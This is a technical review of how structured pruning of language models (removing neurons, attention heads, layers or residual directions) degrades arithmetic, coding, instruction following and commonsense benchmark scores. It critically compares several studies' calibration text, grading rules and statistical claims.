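| 35% | 57.9 (99.6) | 22.4 (58.5) | 43.3 (13.0) | 6.7 (92.0) |

The paper places a threshold at 15–20%, beyond which accuracy falls more steeply. This describes the 7B code model fairly well, but the other three models fit it less closely. The 7B math model loses about three points with each step from 10% to 25%, then 14 points in the next step. The 1.5B math model starts to slip after 10% and drops sharply after 25%. The 1.5B code model has no threshold. Its largest loss, 15 points or 25 of HumanEval's 164 problems, comes from removing the first 5% of its neurons.

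The smaller models lose more of their accuracy. At 35% pruning, the 7B math model keeps 61% of its original accuracy and the 1.5B version keeps 27%. For code, the figures are 51% and 11%. The paper's explanation is that larger models have more redundant neurons. Sok and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wanda-SP, under which Gemma 3 12B kept 40% of its GSM8K score and Gemma 3 4B kept 6%.

In this sweep code fell faster than arithmetic, the reverse of the order in Sok and colleagues' models. I would not put much weight on the reversal, since the researchers tested arithmetic and code on different models. The pruning also favored arithmetic, because they ranked the math models' neurons using prompts from GSM8K's own training set, but ranked the code models' neurons using general programming requests that resemble HumanEval less closely. They didn't measure perplexity or commonsense, so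 we can't tell from this sweep whether arithmetic or code fell before those.

After pruning removed 30% of its neurons, the 7B math model failed to end 99.7% of its outputs properly, yet it still got 68.7% of the problems right. At least 68% of its outputs must therefore have contained a correct answer and then continued, usually repeating symbols or phrases until they reached the length limit. The paper calls this a Type 1 trap. It is easy to work around, because the program running the model can stop it as soon as it completes the answer. In a Type 2 trap, the reasoning breaks down before the model reaches an answer. Type 2 traps become more common as pruning goes deeper.

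The models may have looped because the researchers recorded neuron activity only while the models read the prompts, so a neuron that matters mainly for ending an answer could have received a low score. By contrast, only 13% of the 7B code model's outputs looped at 35% pruning, even though its accuracy had halved. Most of its failures were therefore probably finished programs that didn't work.

### When instruction following falls first

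Salim and colleagues reached a different order. They used the Taylor score to remove heads and neurons together from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at ratios from 0.1 to 0.7, and sorted their tests into three groups:

- Instruction following: IFEval, and JSONSchemaBench, which checks whether the output fits a specified data structure.
- Knowledge and reasoning: nine question sets, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
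- Language modelling: perplexity on WikiText and C4, and BLiMP, which checks whether a model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than a similar ungrammatical one.

Instruction following collapsed first. By a pruning ratio of 0.3, the IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41 and the JSONSchemaBench score had largely collapsed. Knowledge and reasoning declined roughly linearly and kept more than half of their original accuracy at a ratio of 0.5. Language modelling degraded last.

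Perplexity and accuracy have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether perplexity is the last to degrade. *GRASPrune* (2026), which introduces a method for pruning neurons and key-value heads under one budget, also reports results for two older methods, LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT. With 60% of Llama 2 7B's parameters removed, both averaged 36.5% on five commonsense tasks where guessing would average 35%, but perplexity on WikiText-2 was 2,725 for LLM-Pruner and 46 for SliceGPT. Perplexity can therefore keep rising after multiple-choice accuracy has fallen nearly to chance.

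None of Salim and colleagues' three groups includes GSM8K. "Reasoning" in their ranking means multiple-choice reasoning, so the 8B sweep can't show whether instruction following falls before arithmetic.

They did test arithmetic in a second sweep, apparently on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. This time they varied the 32 calibration examples. The last column is the average of MMLU and the two ARC sets.

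| Calibration text | Pruning ratio | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU and ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned model | 0 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 54.5 |
| BookCorpus | 0.1 | 18.7 | 70.2 | 50.5 |
| BookCorpus | 0.3 | 4.2 | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| BookCorpus | 0.5 | 1.5 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.1 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.3 | 50.6 | 54.6 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 19.6 | 30.9 | 29.5 |

With book text as the calibration text, which contains little arithmetic, the first pruning step lowered the arithmetic score by three-quarters and the IFEval score by only 8%. With GSM8K examples instead, the arithmetic score barely fell at a pruning level of 0.1, then declined about as fast as the IFEval score until 0.5, where arithmetic had lost more.

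Instruction following wasn't the first ability to fall with either calibration text. At 0.3, the model kept about 70% of its IFEval score with both texts. Its margin over the 25% guessing rate on MMLU and ARC fell further, to 40% of the original margin with book text and 51% with GSM8K examples. So the order the paper reports may be specific to the 8B model, or to how the paper grouped and scored its tests.

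### Why IFEval rose in another sweep

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, reported nearly the opposite order from Salim and colleagues. Martra removed 10% to 60% of the feed-forward neurons from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, taking the same share from each layer and leaving the attention heads intact. Both were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Martra scored each neuron's importance without calibration text, by adding the range of its gate weights (from the most negative to the most positive) to the range of its up weights, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons first.

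The results for the 3B model, with perplexity measured on WikiText, were:

| Neurons removed | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Perplexity | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.8 | 56.1 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 14.2 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 29.1 | 61.6 | 39.7 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 23.1 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 25.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 16.5 |
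| 50% | 1.4 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 51.2 | 74.8 | 16.3 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 50.3 | 162.5 | 13.3 |

Martra emphasises the width at which each layer has 2.4 neurons for every entry in the residual stream. Reaching this width took a 10% cut of the 3B model, which raised its IFEval score by 39%, and a 40% cut of the 1B model, which raised its score by 46%. Both models scored above their starting values on IFEval at every pruned width. Martra suggests that pruning may remove spurious patterns memorised during training, which would help the model follow instructions.

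The gains are small. The 3B model's rise from 9.4% to 13.1% means it satisfied 71 of IFEval's 541 prompts instead of 51. But the score rose at all twelve pruned settings, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

The most obvious difference is that Salim and colleagues pruned instruction-tuned models. Martra tested this by pruning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with the same score and the same heads spared. Its IFEval result fell from 36.4% to 14.6% at the 40% cut, while the base model's rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. At 60%, both scored 13.7%. The directions differ because base models mostly lack the instruction-following ability that tuned models can lose.

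Martra reads the convergence as a sign that pruning removes what instruction tuning added and leaves the base model's ability intact. I think it is more likely that a damaged model scores roughly 13% to 15% on IFEval by chance. At the 60% cut, the 1B base model's perplexity had risen from 11.6 to 323, and its HellaSwag score was close to chance. It is hard to believe that such a model follows instructions better than the intact one. Repetitive text can happen to meet a minimum word count or contain no commas. Scores for each type of instruction would show whether the gains come from rules that are easy to satisfy by chance.

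Pruning also raised one TruthfulQA score in both models. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and this score measures how much probability the model gives to all the true answers. The score for choosing the single best answer barely changed in the 1B model, so Martra attributes the rise to flatter probabilities rather than greater truthfulness.

Neither of the remaining differences between the experiments is needed to explain their conflicting results. Only Salim and colleagues removed attention heads, but Martra's tuned model lost most of its instruction following even without that. Removing heads might make the loss worse, but nobody has tested this by pruning the same model with the same score, with and without removing heads.

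The importance score alone can't explain whether IFEval rises or falls either, since pruning with Martra's score raised it in the base model and lowered it in the tuned one. Martra argues that the pattern is specific to this score, because three other scores based only on weights ruined the 1B model at a 10% cut. But that comparison used only perplexity, so it doesn't show how those scores, or the Taylor score, would affect IFEval in a base model.

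### Does arithmetic collapse before everything else?

Arithmetic falls well before most of the usual commonsense tasks. After Martra's 20% cut, the 3B model retained 27% of its GSM8K score. Its margin above chance was 75% of the original on HellaSwag, 84% on PIQA and 71% on WinoGrande. Arithmetic can be compared only loosely with perplexity, but the first 10% cut raised perplexity by 28% and nearly halved the GSM8K score.

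Scores on two multiple-choice tests fell even faster. At the same 20% cut, the model kept only 13% of its margin on MMLU. Its BoolQ score dropped to 39.7%, close to the 38% a model would get by always answering "no". If pruning biased the model toward "no", the drop could make the damage to reading comprehension look worse than it is.

MMLU scores don't always follow this pattern. In Sok and colleagues' Llama model, Wanda-SP left 83% of the margin on MMLU but less than a third of the GSM8K score. One possible explanation is that Martra's experiment removed only neurons, and these store much of the factual knowledge that MMLU tests. But the two experiments also differ in their models and importance scores, so comparing them can't confirm this.

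In the models tested on all three abilities, code held up better than arithmetic but worse than commonsense. Wanda-SP left 49% to 75% of the HumanEval score in the models in the first table, compared with 6% to 31% of the GSM8K score, so grouping arithmetic and code together as the first abilities to collapse hides a large difference. The comparison between arithmetic and instruction following is the least certain, because in Salim and colleagues' 3B sweep, changing 32 calibration examples determined whether arithmetic fell well before instruction following or at about the same time.

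### Wrong sums and unreadable answers

A model can lose points on GSM8K because it gets the problem wrong or because it never gives an answer the grading program can read. Salim and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They graded answers with a lenient rule that doesn't require the requested format. They then flagged outputs as degenerate if the text was highly compressible or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it.

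Degenerate outputs rose from 0.3% of GSM8K answers in the unpruned model to 27% at a pruning ratio of 0.5. The share was 51% when the calibration data was book text and 10% when it was GSM8K examples. Salim and colleagues conclude that the drop in the GSM8K score overstates the loss of reasoning, and that much of the damage is a failure to respond coherently.

That is only partly convincing. Degenerate outputs made up about 30% of the failures at 0.5, so most of the wrong answers were coherent enough to pass the filter. A model that loops may also be getting the arithmetic wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the pruned model writes a long string of threes added to 30 and gives the total as 9.

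The results at the lightest cut are stronger evidence that pruning damaged arithmetic itself. With book text at a ratio of 0.1, GSM8K fell from 72.3 to 18.7 under the lenient grading rule, while IFEval fell only from 76.4 to 70.2. Bad formatting is unlikely to explain the loss of three-quarters of the arithmetic score in a model that still follows most instructions.

*From Local to Global* (2025) used an even more forgiving rule, counting an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output. Wanda-SP, calibrated on ordinary web text, still reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3-8B, a model trained to reason at length, to 0% at 20% pruning. The right number never appeared, so formatting can't be the whole problem, although the model could also have been producing nonsense.

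Some strict versions of the GSM8K test require a particular marker before the final number, so a model that omits the marker gets no credit for a correct answer. Martra reduced this risk by putting five worked examples in the prompt, and Sok and colleagues used eight, but a damaged model may not copy the pattern reliably.

The 7B math model's score depended heavily on the grading rule. The grading program looked for the boxed answer the prompt had asked for and ignored the endless repetition that followed. At the 30% cut, those outputs scored 68.7%, but they would have scored at most 0.3% if the program had also required the model to stop.

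## Experiments that vary which neurons, heads or layers are removed

An experiment that removes more and more neurons or heads according to a single ranking can't show whether arithmetic is fragile in itself or whether that ranking happened to remove the units used for arithmetic. Sok and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking matters a great deal, because their two ways of choosing attention heads left Llama 3.1 8B with very different GSM8K scores. Other experiments fix how much is removed and vary which units are removed, which text guides the choice, or whether whole layers are removed instead of parts of layers.

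### Removing the neurons that a task uses most

The math and code models in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* declined gradually because the researchers removed the neurons least specific to the target task first. Their selectivity score compares the average absolute size of a neuron's activation on the target prompts with its average on the other prompts, which the paper calls distractors:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a_{\text{task}}-a_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}.$$

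Here $a_{\text{task}}$ and $a_{\text{other}}$ are the two averages, and $\sigma$ is the neuron's standard deviation over all prompts, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on math and 0.4 on the distractors, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 1. A negative score means the neuron is more active on the distractors.

The researchers compared this selective pruning with random and reverse pruning. Random pruning, run with two seeds, left less accuracy than selective pruning in all four models at every pruning level. Reverse pruning removed the highest-scoring neurons first. It brought the models close to failure at 5% and eliminated their accuracy on the target task at about 10%, where they often wrote nonsense. Selective pruning of the same number of neurons left the 7B math model with 92% accuracy on GSM8K.

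The researchers also gave the pruned models reading-comprehension questions and conversation prompts, and measured how closely the answers resembled those of the unpruned model. The answers stayed relatively close after reverse pruning, so it had not simply broken the whole model. They changed most after selective pruning. The same math model can therefore lose its math ability or its conversational ability, depending on which neurons are removed.

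The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because GSM8K gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, while a similarity score gives most of the credit to a slightly garbled reply. The collapse also doesn't prove that the removed neurons do arithmetic. They were selected because they respond to math prompts, and they could include neurons that handle digits or mathematical notation in general. Testing the reverse-pruned math models on code would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers left code out of the distractors because math and code may share skills.

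The score also doesn't measure how heavily the model uses a neuron for a task overall. A neuron with average activations of 0.5 on math and 0.8 on the distractors has the same difference as one with 0.1 and 0.4, so selective pruning can remove neurons that the model uses fairly heavily for math. The paper gives this as one reason accuracy falls even when pruning starts with the least specific neurons.

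### One head at a time

Attention heads differ even more in importance. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, which affects the answers in the same way as deleting it. They did this in two Qwen2.5-Math models, a general Qwen2.5 model and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested each altered model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in seven subjects.

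Removing head 3 in the first layer reduced accuracy on 500 problems to near zero, a drop too large to be due to chance. A pruning method that scores even one such head as unimportant can therefore ruin a model at a tiny pruning ratio. Nguyen and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they compare the result with an earlier finding that a few weights in the early layers have an unusually large effect. Many pruning methods avoid the problem by leaving the first layers unpruned, as Ma and colleagues did.

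Most other heads made little difference, and removing some seemed to help. The largest gain the paper highlights came from removing head 0 in layer 15 of the 1.5B math model, which raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 points.

That gain is much less impressive given how many heads the researchers tested. They tested all 12 heads in each of four layers, which makes 48 altered models. Scoring each model in seven subjects gave 336 comparisons with the unpruned model. A chart in the appendix adds the 12 heads of another layer.

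Counting and probability has only 38 questions, so 16 points is six questions. Suppose removing a head has no effect on ability but changes the result on ten of the 38 questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. A net gain of at least six questions would then happen 5.5% of the time. Among 48 heads, two or three would show such a gain by luck in this subject alone.

The paper's evidence that removing heads consistently helps has the same weakness. For each subject and layer, the paper takes the highest score from removing any one head and subtracts the unpruned model's score. The highest of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat a single baseline score even if no removal helps. Results for individual heads are more mixed. Removing head 7 in layer 21 of the 1.5B model raised geometry from 49% to 61% but lowered precalculus from 66% to 59%. Overall, the model solved about seven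 more of the 500 problems.

A second experiment is more convincing because it used separate problems for choosing heads and for testing. Nguyen and colleagues used 1,500 training problems to train a small selector to choose which head to switch off for a given question. On new problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least one of $N$ attempts was right more often than with ordinary random sampling, for nearly every $N$. But this method switches off a different head for each attempt, so part of the gain may come from more varied attempts. The result doesn't show that permanently deleting any one head improves the model.

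### Web text or word problems

Most pruning methods rank units using calibration text, and changing that text can affect arithmetic as much as changing the method. *From Local to Global* tested this with Wanda-SP and its own method, GISP (global iterative structured pruning). GISP uses the Taylor score but compares units across the whole model instead of within each layer. It also prunes in 112 steps, recalculating the scores after each one to account for the units already removed.

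The researchers calibrated both methods on either 500 passages of web text from C4 or 500 problems with solutions from GSM8K's training set. They did no retraining. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems under the paper's lenient grading rule.

| Model | Method | Pruning ratio | Calibrated on C4 | Calibrated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3-8B (unpruned: 73.5) | Wanda-SP | 20% | 0.0 | 29.2 |
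| | GISP | 20% | 25.3 | 67.9 |
| | GISP | 30% | 14.3 | 50.8 |
| | GISP | 40% | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (unpruned: 96.7) | Wanda-SP | 20% | 25.4 | 85.9 |
| | Wanda-SP | 30% | 2.8 | 16.4 |
| | GISP | 20% | 47.3 | 90.5 |
| | GISP | 30% | 9.3 | 79.7 |

The 20% cut alone therefore doesn't explain Wanda-SP's fall to 0% on the DeepSeek model. At the same ratio, with arithmetic problems as calibration text, the model scored 29% with Wanda-SP and 68% with GISP. On Qwen3-8B at 20%, switching the calibration text from web text to GSM8K problems raised Wanda-SP's score by 60 points, while switching from Wanda-SP to GISP raised the score by only 22 points with web text and 5 with GSM8K problems.

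Good calibration text can't rescue every method, though. At 30%, Wanda-SP fell to 16% on Qwen3-8B even with GSM8K problems, while GISP kept 80%.

Testing only commonsense would hide the effect of calibration text on Wanda-SP. When *From Local to Global* used Wanda-SP to prune 20% of Llama 2 13B, the seven-task average was 66.4 with web text and 66.3 with text from the tasks' own training sets. LLM-Pruner did worse with the task text, averaging 57.3 against 65.6 with web text.

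GISP can also preserve multiple-choice scores directly. For these tasks, it can replace the loss in the Taylor score with the gap between the loss on right answers, $\mathcal{L}_+$, and the loss on wrong ones, $\mathcal{L}_-$:

$$I_w = \left|\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_+}{\partial w}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_-}{\partial w}\right)w\right|.$$

When GISP removed 50% of Llama 2 13B, the pruned model's commonsense average was 48.7 with calibration on web text, 55.7 with calibration on text from the commonsense tasks, and 57.5 when GISP also used this score. More than a third of the gain from changing the text came from BoolQ, which rose from 58 to 76. A pruned model's high commonsense average may therefore reflect calibration for those tasks and be a poor guide to its other abilities.

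Calibrating on GSM8K training problems and then testing on GSM8K carries a similar risk. The training and test problems share a style, so calibration may preserve a particular way of writing answers as well as arithmetic. Results on other kinds of math would help show how far the benefit extends.

Ding and colleagues found a similar effect on code, and recovery training did not remove it. They pruned a Llama 3.1 8B model by 20%, apparently with SliceGPT, using either C4 or Tulu 3, the instruction data from the model's own training. They then recovery-trained the pruned models on Tulu 3 or the smaller Alpaca.

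| Calibration text | Recovery text | Seven commonsense tasks | IFEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Alpaca | 67.2 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| C4 | Tulu 3 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 19.9 |
| Tulu 3 | Alpaca | 67.9 | 49.5 | 69.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

The commonsense averages are within two points of one another, but the HumanEval+ scores range from 4 to 70. Recovery fine-tuning on Tulu 3 did not make up for the wrong calibration text. When the calibration text was right, Alpaca worked as well as Tulu 3 for code, although it was worse for instruction following.

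Calibration text matters much less when pruning removes whole layers by Block Influence, which scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. Ding and colleagues calculated the scores with five different texts. The order of the layers changed slightly, but the six lowest-scoring layers of the 32 were the same every time, and they were adjacent. This makes layer removal more predictable, but it also means researchers can't protect arithmetic by calculating Block Influence on arithmetic problems.

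### Removing directions instead of neurons

Neurons and heads are convenient units to delete, but an ability may not correspond to particular ones. SliceGPT, an older method, rotates the residual stream so that its axes are the principal components of the calibration data, then deletes the axes with the least variation. A direction with little variation can still matter if the weights applied to it are large. For example, a signal of size 1 with weights of size 10 contributes 10 to the output, while a signal of size 5 with weights of size 1 contributes 5. SliceGPT would delete the first direction and keep the second.

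Tang, Alistarh and Shen (2026), in *WUSPruner*, choose the axes using both the signals and the weights. Let $X$ hold the signals entering a weight matrix $W$, with one row per calibration token. Any invertible matrix $T$ can change the axes without changing the output:

$$XW=(XT^{\top})(T^{-\top}W).$$

The difference appears only when pruning deletes some of the new axes. In most choices of axes, the errors from different deletions interact, so adding up individual importance scores gives the wrong total. Tang and colleagues find axes on which these interactions disappear. They factor $X^\top X$ as $L_XL_X^\top$ and $WW^\top$ as $L_WL_W^\top$, take the singular value decomposition $L_W^\top L_X=USV^\top$, and set

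$$T=S^{-1/2}U^\top L_W^\top.$$

Deleting a set $\mathcal{D}$ of axes then causes a squared error of exactly $\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}s_i^2$, where the $s_i$ are the entries of $S$. Deleting the axes with the smallest $s_i$ therefore minimizes the error, and a standard theorem on matrix approximation shows that no other set of axes can do better.

That proof covers only a single matrix on the calibration text. WUSPruner also works on blocks of the input instead of the full matrix to save computation. Unlike ordinary width pruning, it keeps the size of the residual stream and replaces each large matrix with a small projection and a narrower matrix.

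Tang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.5-9B at a 25% compression ratio. They calibrated every method on 128 code and 128 math examples from instruction datasets, not from the benchmarks' training sets. The six multiple-choice tasks below include MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, and perplexity is the average over three texts.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | Six multiple-choice tasks | Perplexity |
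|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.8 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 69.3 | 11.1 |
| Wanda-SP | 4.9 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 43.5 | 71.8 |
| SliceGPT | 62.8 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 35.4 | 56.4 |
| WUSPruner | 64.0 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 49.1 | 26.8 |

Wanda-SP damaged arithmetic and code more than multiple-choice performance, while SliceGPT did the opposite. Guessing would average about 29% on the multiple-choice tasks. Wanda-SP kept 36% of the original model's margin above that level, but only 6% of its HumanEval score and 5% of its GSM8K score. SliceGPT kept 16% of the multiple-choice margin, 74% of the HumanEval score and 65% of the GSM8K score. Both methods were tested with the same model, calibration text and compression ratio, so arithmetic and code don't have to collapse before multiple choice.

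A likely reason is that SliceGPT kept the directions that vary most in math and code and deleted those that matter mainly for other text. Its multiple-choice average was higher, at 41.0, when Tang and colleagues calibrated it on Wikipedia. They didn't report math and code scores for that version, so how much the calibration text contributed is unclear. Calibrating on math and code examples was not enough by itself, since Wanda-SP used the same examples and still lost nearly all its arithmetic ability.

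WUSPruner was better than SliceGPT on every measure in the table, but its lead on HumanEval was only two problems. The paper emphasizes an 18-point lead on GSM-Platinum (37.3 against 19.3). GSM-Platinum is GSM8K with faulty questions removed, so scores on the two tests should be similar, yet the unpruned model scored 87.4 on GSM8K and only 70.6 on GSM-Platinum. This drop seems more likely to come from a difference in prompts or grading than from harder arithmetic, and the same difference may account for part of WUSPruner's lead.

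Tang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen2.5-72B by 25%, this time using Wikipedia as the calibration text. After pruning with WUSPruner, these models kept 76% and 75% of their multiple-choice margins, compared with 55% for the 9B model, also calibrated on Wikipedia. Larger models seem to lose less, as in the neuron sweeps. But Tang and colleagues tested the two larger models only on multiple choice and perplexity, so the results don't show whether larger models also lose less of their arithmetic and coding ability.

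### Width and depth after recovery training

Ding and colleagues made the broadest comparison of width and depth pruning, with 17 tasks and cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the instruction-following version on the seven commonsense tasks ("classification") and five others ("generation"), including IFEval and HumanEval. They trained the other version to write out long chains of reasoning and tested it on five harder sets of math, code and science problems.

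The table gives the average percentage lost from the unpruned score for four depth-pruning and two width-pruning methods. All the pruned models were scored after recovery training with LoRA, so these losses are the damage that remained.

| Share removed | What goes | Classification | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | layers | 10.2% | 22.9% | 43.6% |
| | width | 13.1% | 22.3% | 50.2% |
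| 40% | layers | 24.9% | 55.6% | 85.4% |
| | width | 30.6% | 41.8% | 77.7% |
| 60% | layers | 41.1% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| | width | 43.7% | 63.7% | 94.6% |

Depth pruning did slightly better than width pruning on classification at every pruning ratio, but width pruning did better on generation at 40% and 60%. Ding and colleagues conclude that preserving depth matters more than preserving width when the cuts are large.

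The results for individual methods give weaker support to that conclusion, because the apparent advantage of width pruning at the 40% cut comes entirely from SliceGPT. SliceGPT lost 27% of its generation score, while LLM-Pruner, the other width method, lost 57%, slightly more than the average for depth pruning. The depth methods also differed widely. ShortGPT, which uses Block Influence, lost 64%, but a method that ranks layers by a Taylor score lost 38%. At the 20% cut, this Taylor method did better on generation than either width method.

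The reasoning results also depend on one method. After a 40% cut, SliceGPT solved 29% of the MATH-500 problems, LLM-Pruner solved none, and the four depth-pruning methods solved between 0.4% and 4.4%. SliceGPT may retain more reasoning ability because it removes directions instead of neurons and heads. If so, its result is weak evidence about width pruning in general.

The averages also understate the damage to code. One of the five generation tests is a TruthfulQA score based on the probabilities of supplied answers, and it barely changes with pruning. At the 60% cut, ShortGPT scored 47.1 on it, slightly above the unpruned model's 46.8, but solved no HumanEval problems.

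The reasoning tests used a different model with shorter recovery training, up to 3,000 steps instead of 10,000, so the larger losses on reasoning don't prove that reasoning is more fragile. Comparing width and depth pruning within each column is safer than comparing results between columns.

### Width and depth before any repair

Recovery training can hide differences in the initial damage. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for pruned Qwen3 models before recovery training. For depth pruning, the researchers removed the nine layers with the lowest Block Influence from 36-layer models (layers 26 to 34 in the 4B model). For width pruning, they shrank the residual stream and removed neurons. A hybrid version narrowed the network and removed three layers.

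GPT-5.5 graded the summaries and the answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | What went | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | nothing | 88.0 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 8.76 | 6.92 |
| | layers | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| | width | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 6.95 | 2.02 |
| | both | 14.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 6.69 | 2.04 |
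| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 92.2 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 8.90 | 7.14 |
| | layers | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | width | 9.5 | 4.9 | 15.6 | 6.83 | 1.86 |
| | both | 4.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 4.25 | 1.98 |

Width and depth pruning both destroyed nearly all of the 4B model's arithmetic and coding ability. But the width-pruned model's summaries still scored 6.95, while the depth-pruned model's summaries scored close to the lowest possible score. Testing only on GSM8K and HumanEval would make the two models look almost equally damaged.

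The width-pruned model wrote poorly in general, scoring only 2.02 on MT-Bench. Summaries may be easier because many wordings are acceptable and the source text supplies most of the words and facts, so a damaged model can do fairly well by copying suitable phrases.

The three pruned 4B models are almost identical in size, although the paper describes the depth cut as about 25% of the parameters and the width and hybrid cuts as 29.5% and 29.4%. Qwen3-4B has 4.02 billion parameters, including one vocabulary matrix that it uses for both input and output. Each layer has about 101 million, so removing nine leaves 3.11 billion. Zhang and colleagues also list 3.11 billion for the width and hybrid models, so all three cuts are about 23%. Their 29.5% matches a calculation that counts the vocabulary matrix twice in the original model but once in the pruned one. The three 8B models are also nearly the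 same size, about 21% smaller than the original.

The depth-pruned models were tested separately with different decoding settings, so the comparison is less exact. The change in settings lowered the unpruned 4B model's summary score only from 8.86 to 8.76. A damaged model might be more sensitive to these settings, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of almost six points, especially as the 8B model shows the same gap.

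Removing three layers and pruning less width gave the 4B model a much better GSM8K score than width pruning alone. On the 8B model, the hybrid did worse on GSM8K and summaries but better on HumanEval, so the results don't show which mixture of width and depth is best. Zhang and colleagues used only Block Influence to choose which nine layers to remove. Ding and colleagues found large differences between ways of choosing layers, so a different choice of nine might have left the 4B model still able to write a summary.

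## Tests of whether the lost ability is gone or only harder to produce

Qwen3-4B solved three-quarters of HumanEval's problems before Zhang and colleagues removed nine of its layers, and none afterwards. Pruning may have destroyed whatever the model needs to write a program, or the right tokens may still be near the top of its ranking, each just below a wrong one that the model picks instead. The score is zero in both cases, but the remedy differs. The model would have to relearn a lost ability through training, whereas a small adjustment or a few more attempts might be enough if the right tokens still rank near the top.

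*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) was an early attempt to distinguish "forgotten" knowledge, which is gone, from "displaced" knowledge, which is only harder to produce. It proposed repairing forgotten knowledge with LoRA, because LoRA changes the weights, and displaced knowledge with better prompts, because they leave the weights alone. The pairing is weak because fine-tuning can also restore displaced knowledge, for example by moving the right token from second place to first. Recovery with LoRA therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. More recent experiments examine what the pruned model produces before any repair.

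### Removing one layer at a time

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, restoring each layer before removing the next. The researchers tested every altered model on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM, a set of news articles to summarize. Removing some layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, had little effect. Removing others caused sharp drops in arithmetic or code performance, and the depths of these layers differed between model families.

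One explanation for such drops is that pruned models get stuck repeating themselves. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers led to recurring loops, less varied reasoning and less self-checking in long answers. Repetition rose with the damage in some of the single-layer tests, such as the removal of layer 2 from Qwen. But near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely coherent. Removing layer 24 from Mistral sharply increased repetition, but scores held up because the model gave a valid answer before rambling.

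Repetition is also a poor gauge of how badly a model is damaged. Zhang and colleagues gave 192 prompts to Qwen3-4B as they removed more and more of its 36 layers. With nine layers gone, 84% of the responses ended in a loop. With more than about 13 gone, the repetition rate fell because the text was too incoherent to form loops.

The coherent failures often contain plain mistakes in calculation. In a word problem from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Gary starts with 4 chickens, ends up with eight times as many, and collects 6 eggs a day from each. The pruned model's plan was correct, and it correctly calculated that there were 32 chickens, but it then wrote "32 × 6 = 364" instead of 192. It next multiplied 364 by 7 to get the weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548.

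Pruned models made similar slips in code. One program opened a list index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one, `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which stops the program from running. Unmatched brackets became much more common when the researchers removed layer 23 from Qwen, and other programs used undefined variables. Mistral sometimes garbled the markers around a block of code, which can make the grading program reject a solution that would otherwise work, so this error is weak evidence about programming ability.

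Calculation errors explain only part of the loss on GSM8K. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 wrong answers from the unpruned Qwen model and 100 from a version that had lost seven layers and then had short fine-tuning. Logic errors accounted for 67 of the first hundred and 66 of the second, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. The unpruned model solves 89% of the problems and the pruned model solves 29%, so per 100 problems attempted, logic errors rose from about 7 to 47 and pure calculation errors from about 1.5 to 16. Roughly two-thirds of the additional failures were therefore logic errors, although the paper emphasizes the rise in calculation errors.

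### Sums with a one-digit answer

The researchers also tested arithmetic without requiring the model to write out a solution. They used 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", limited the possible answers to the ten digits, and checked whether the right digit had the highest probability. Although errors can't build up over a single-token answer, removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both accuracy and the probability of the right digit. These were largely the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

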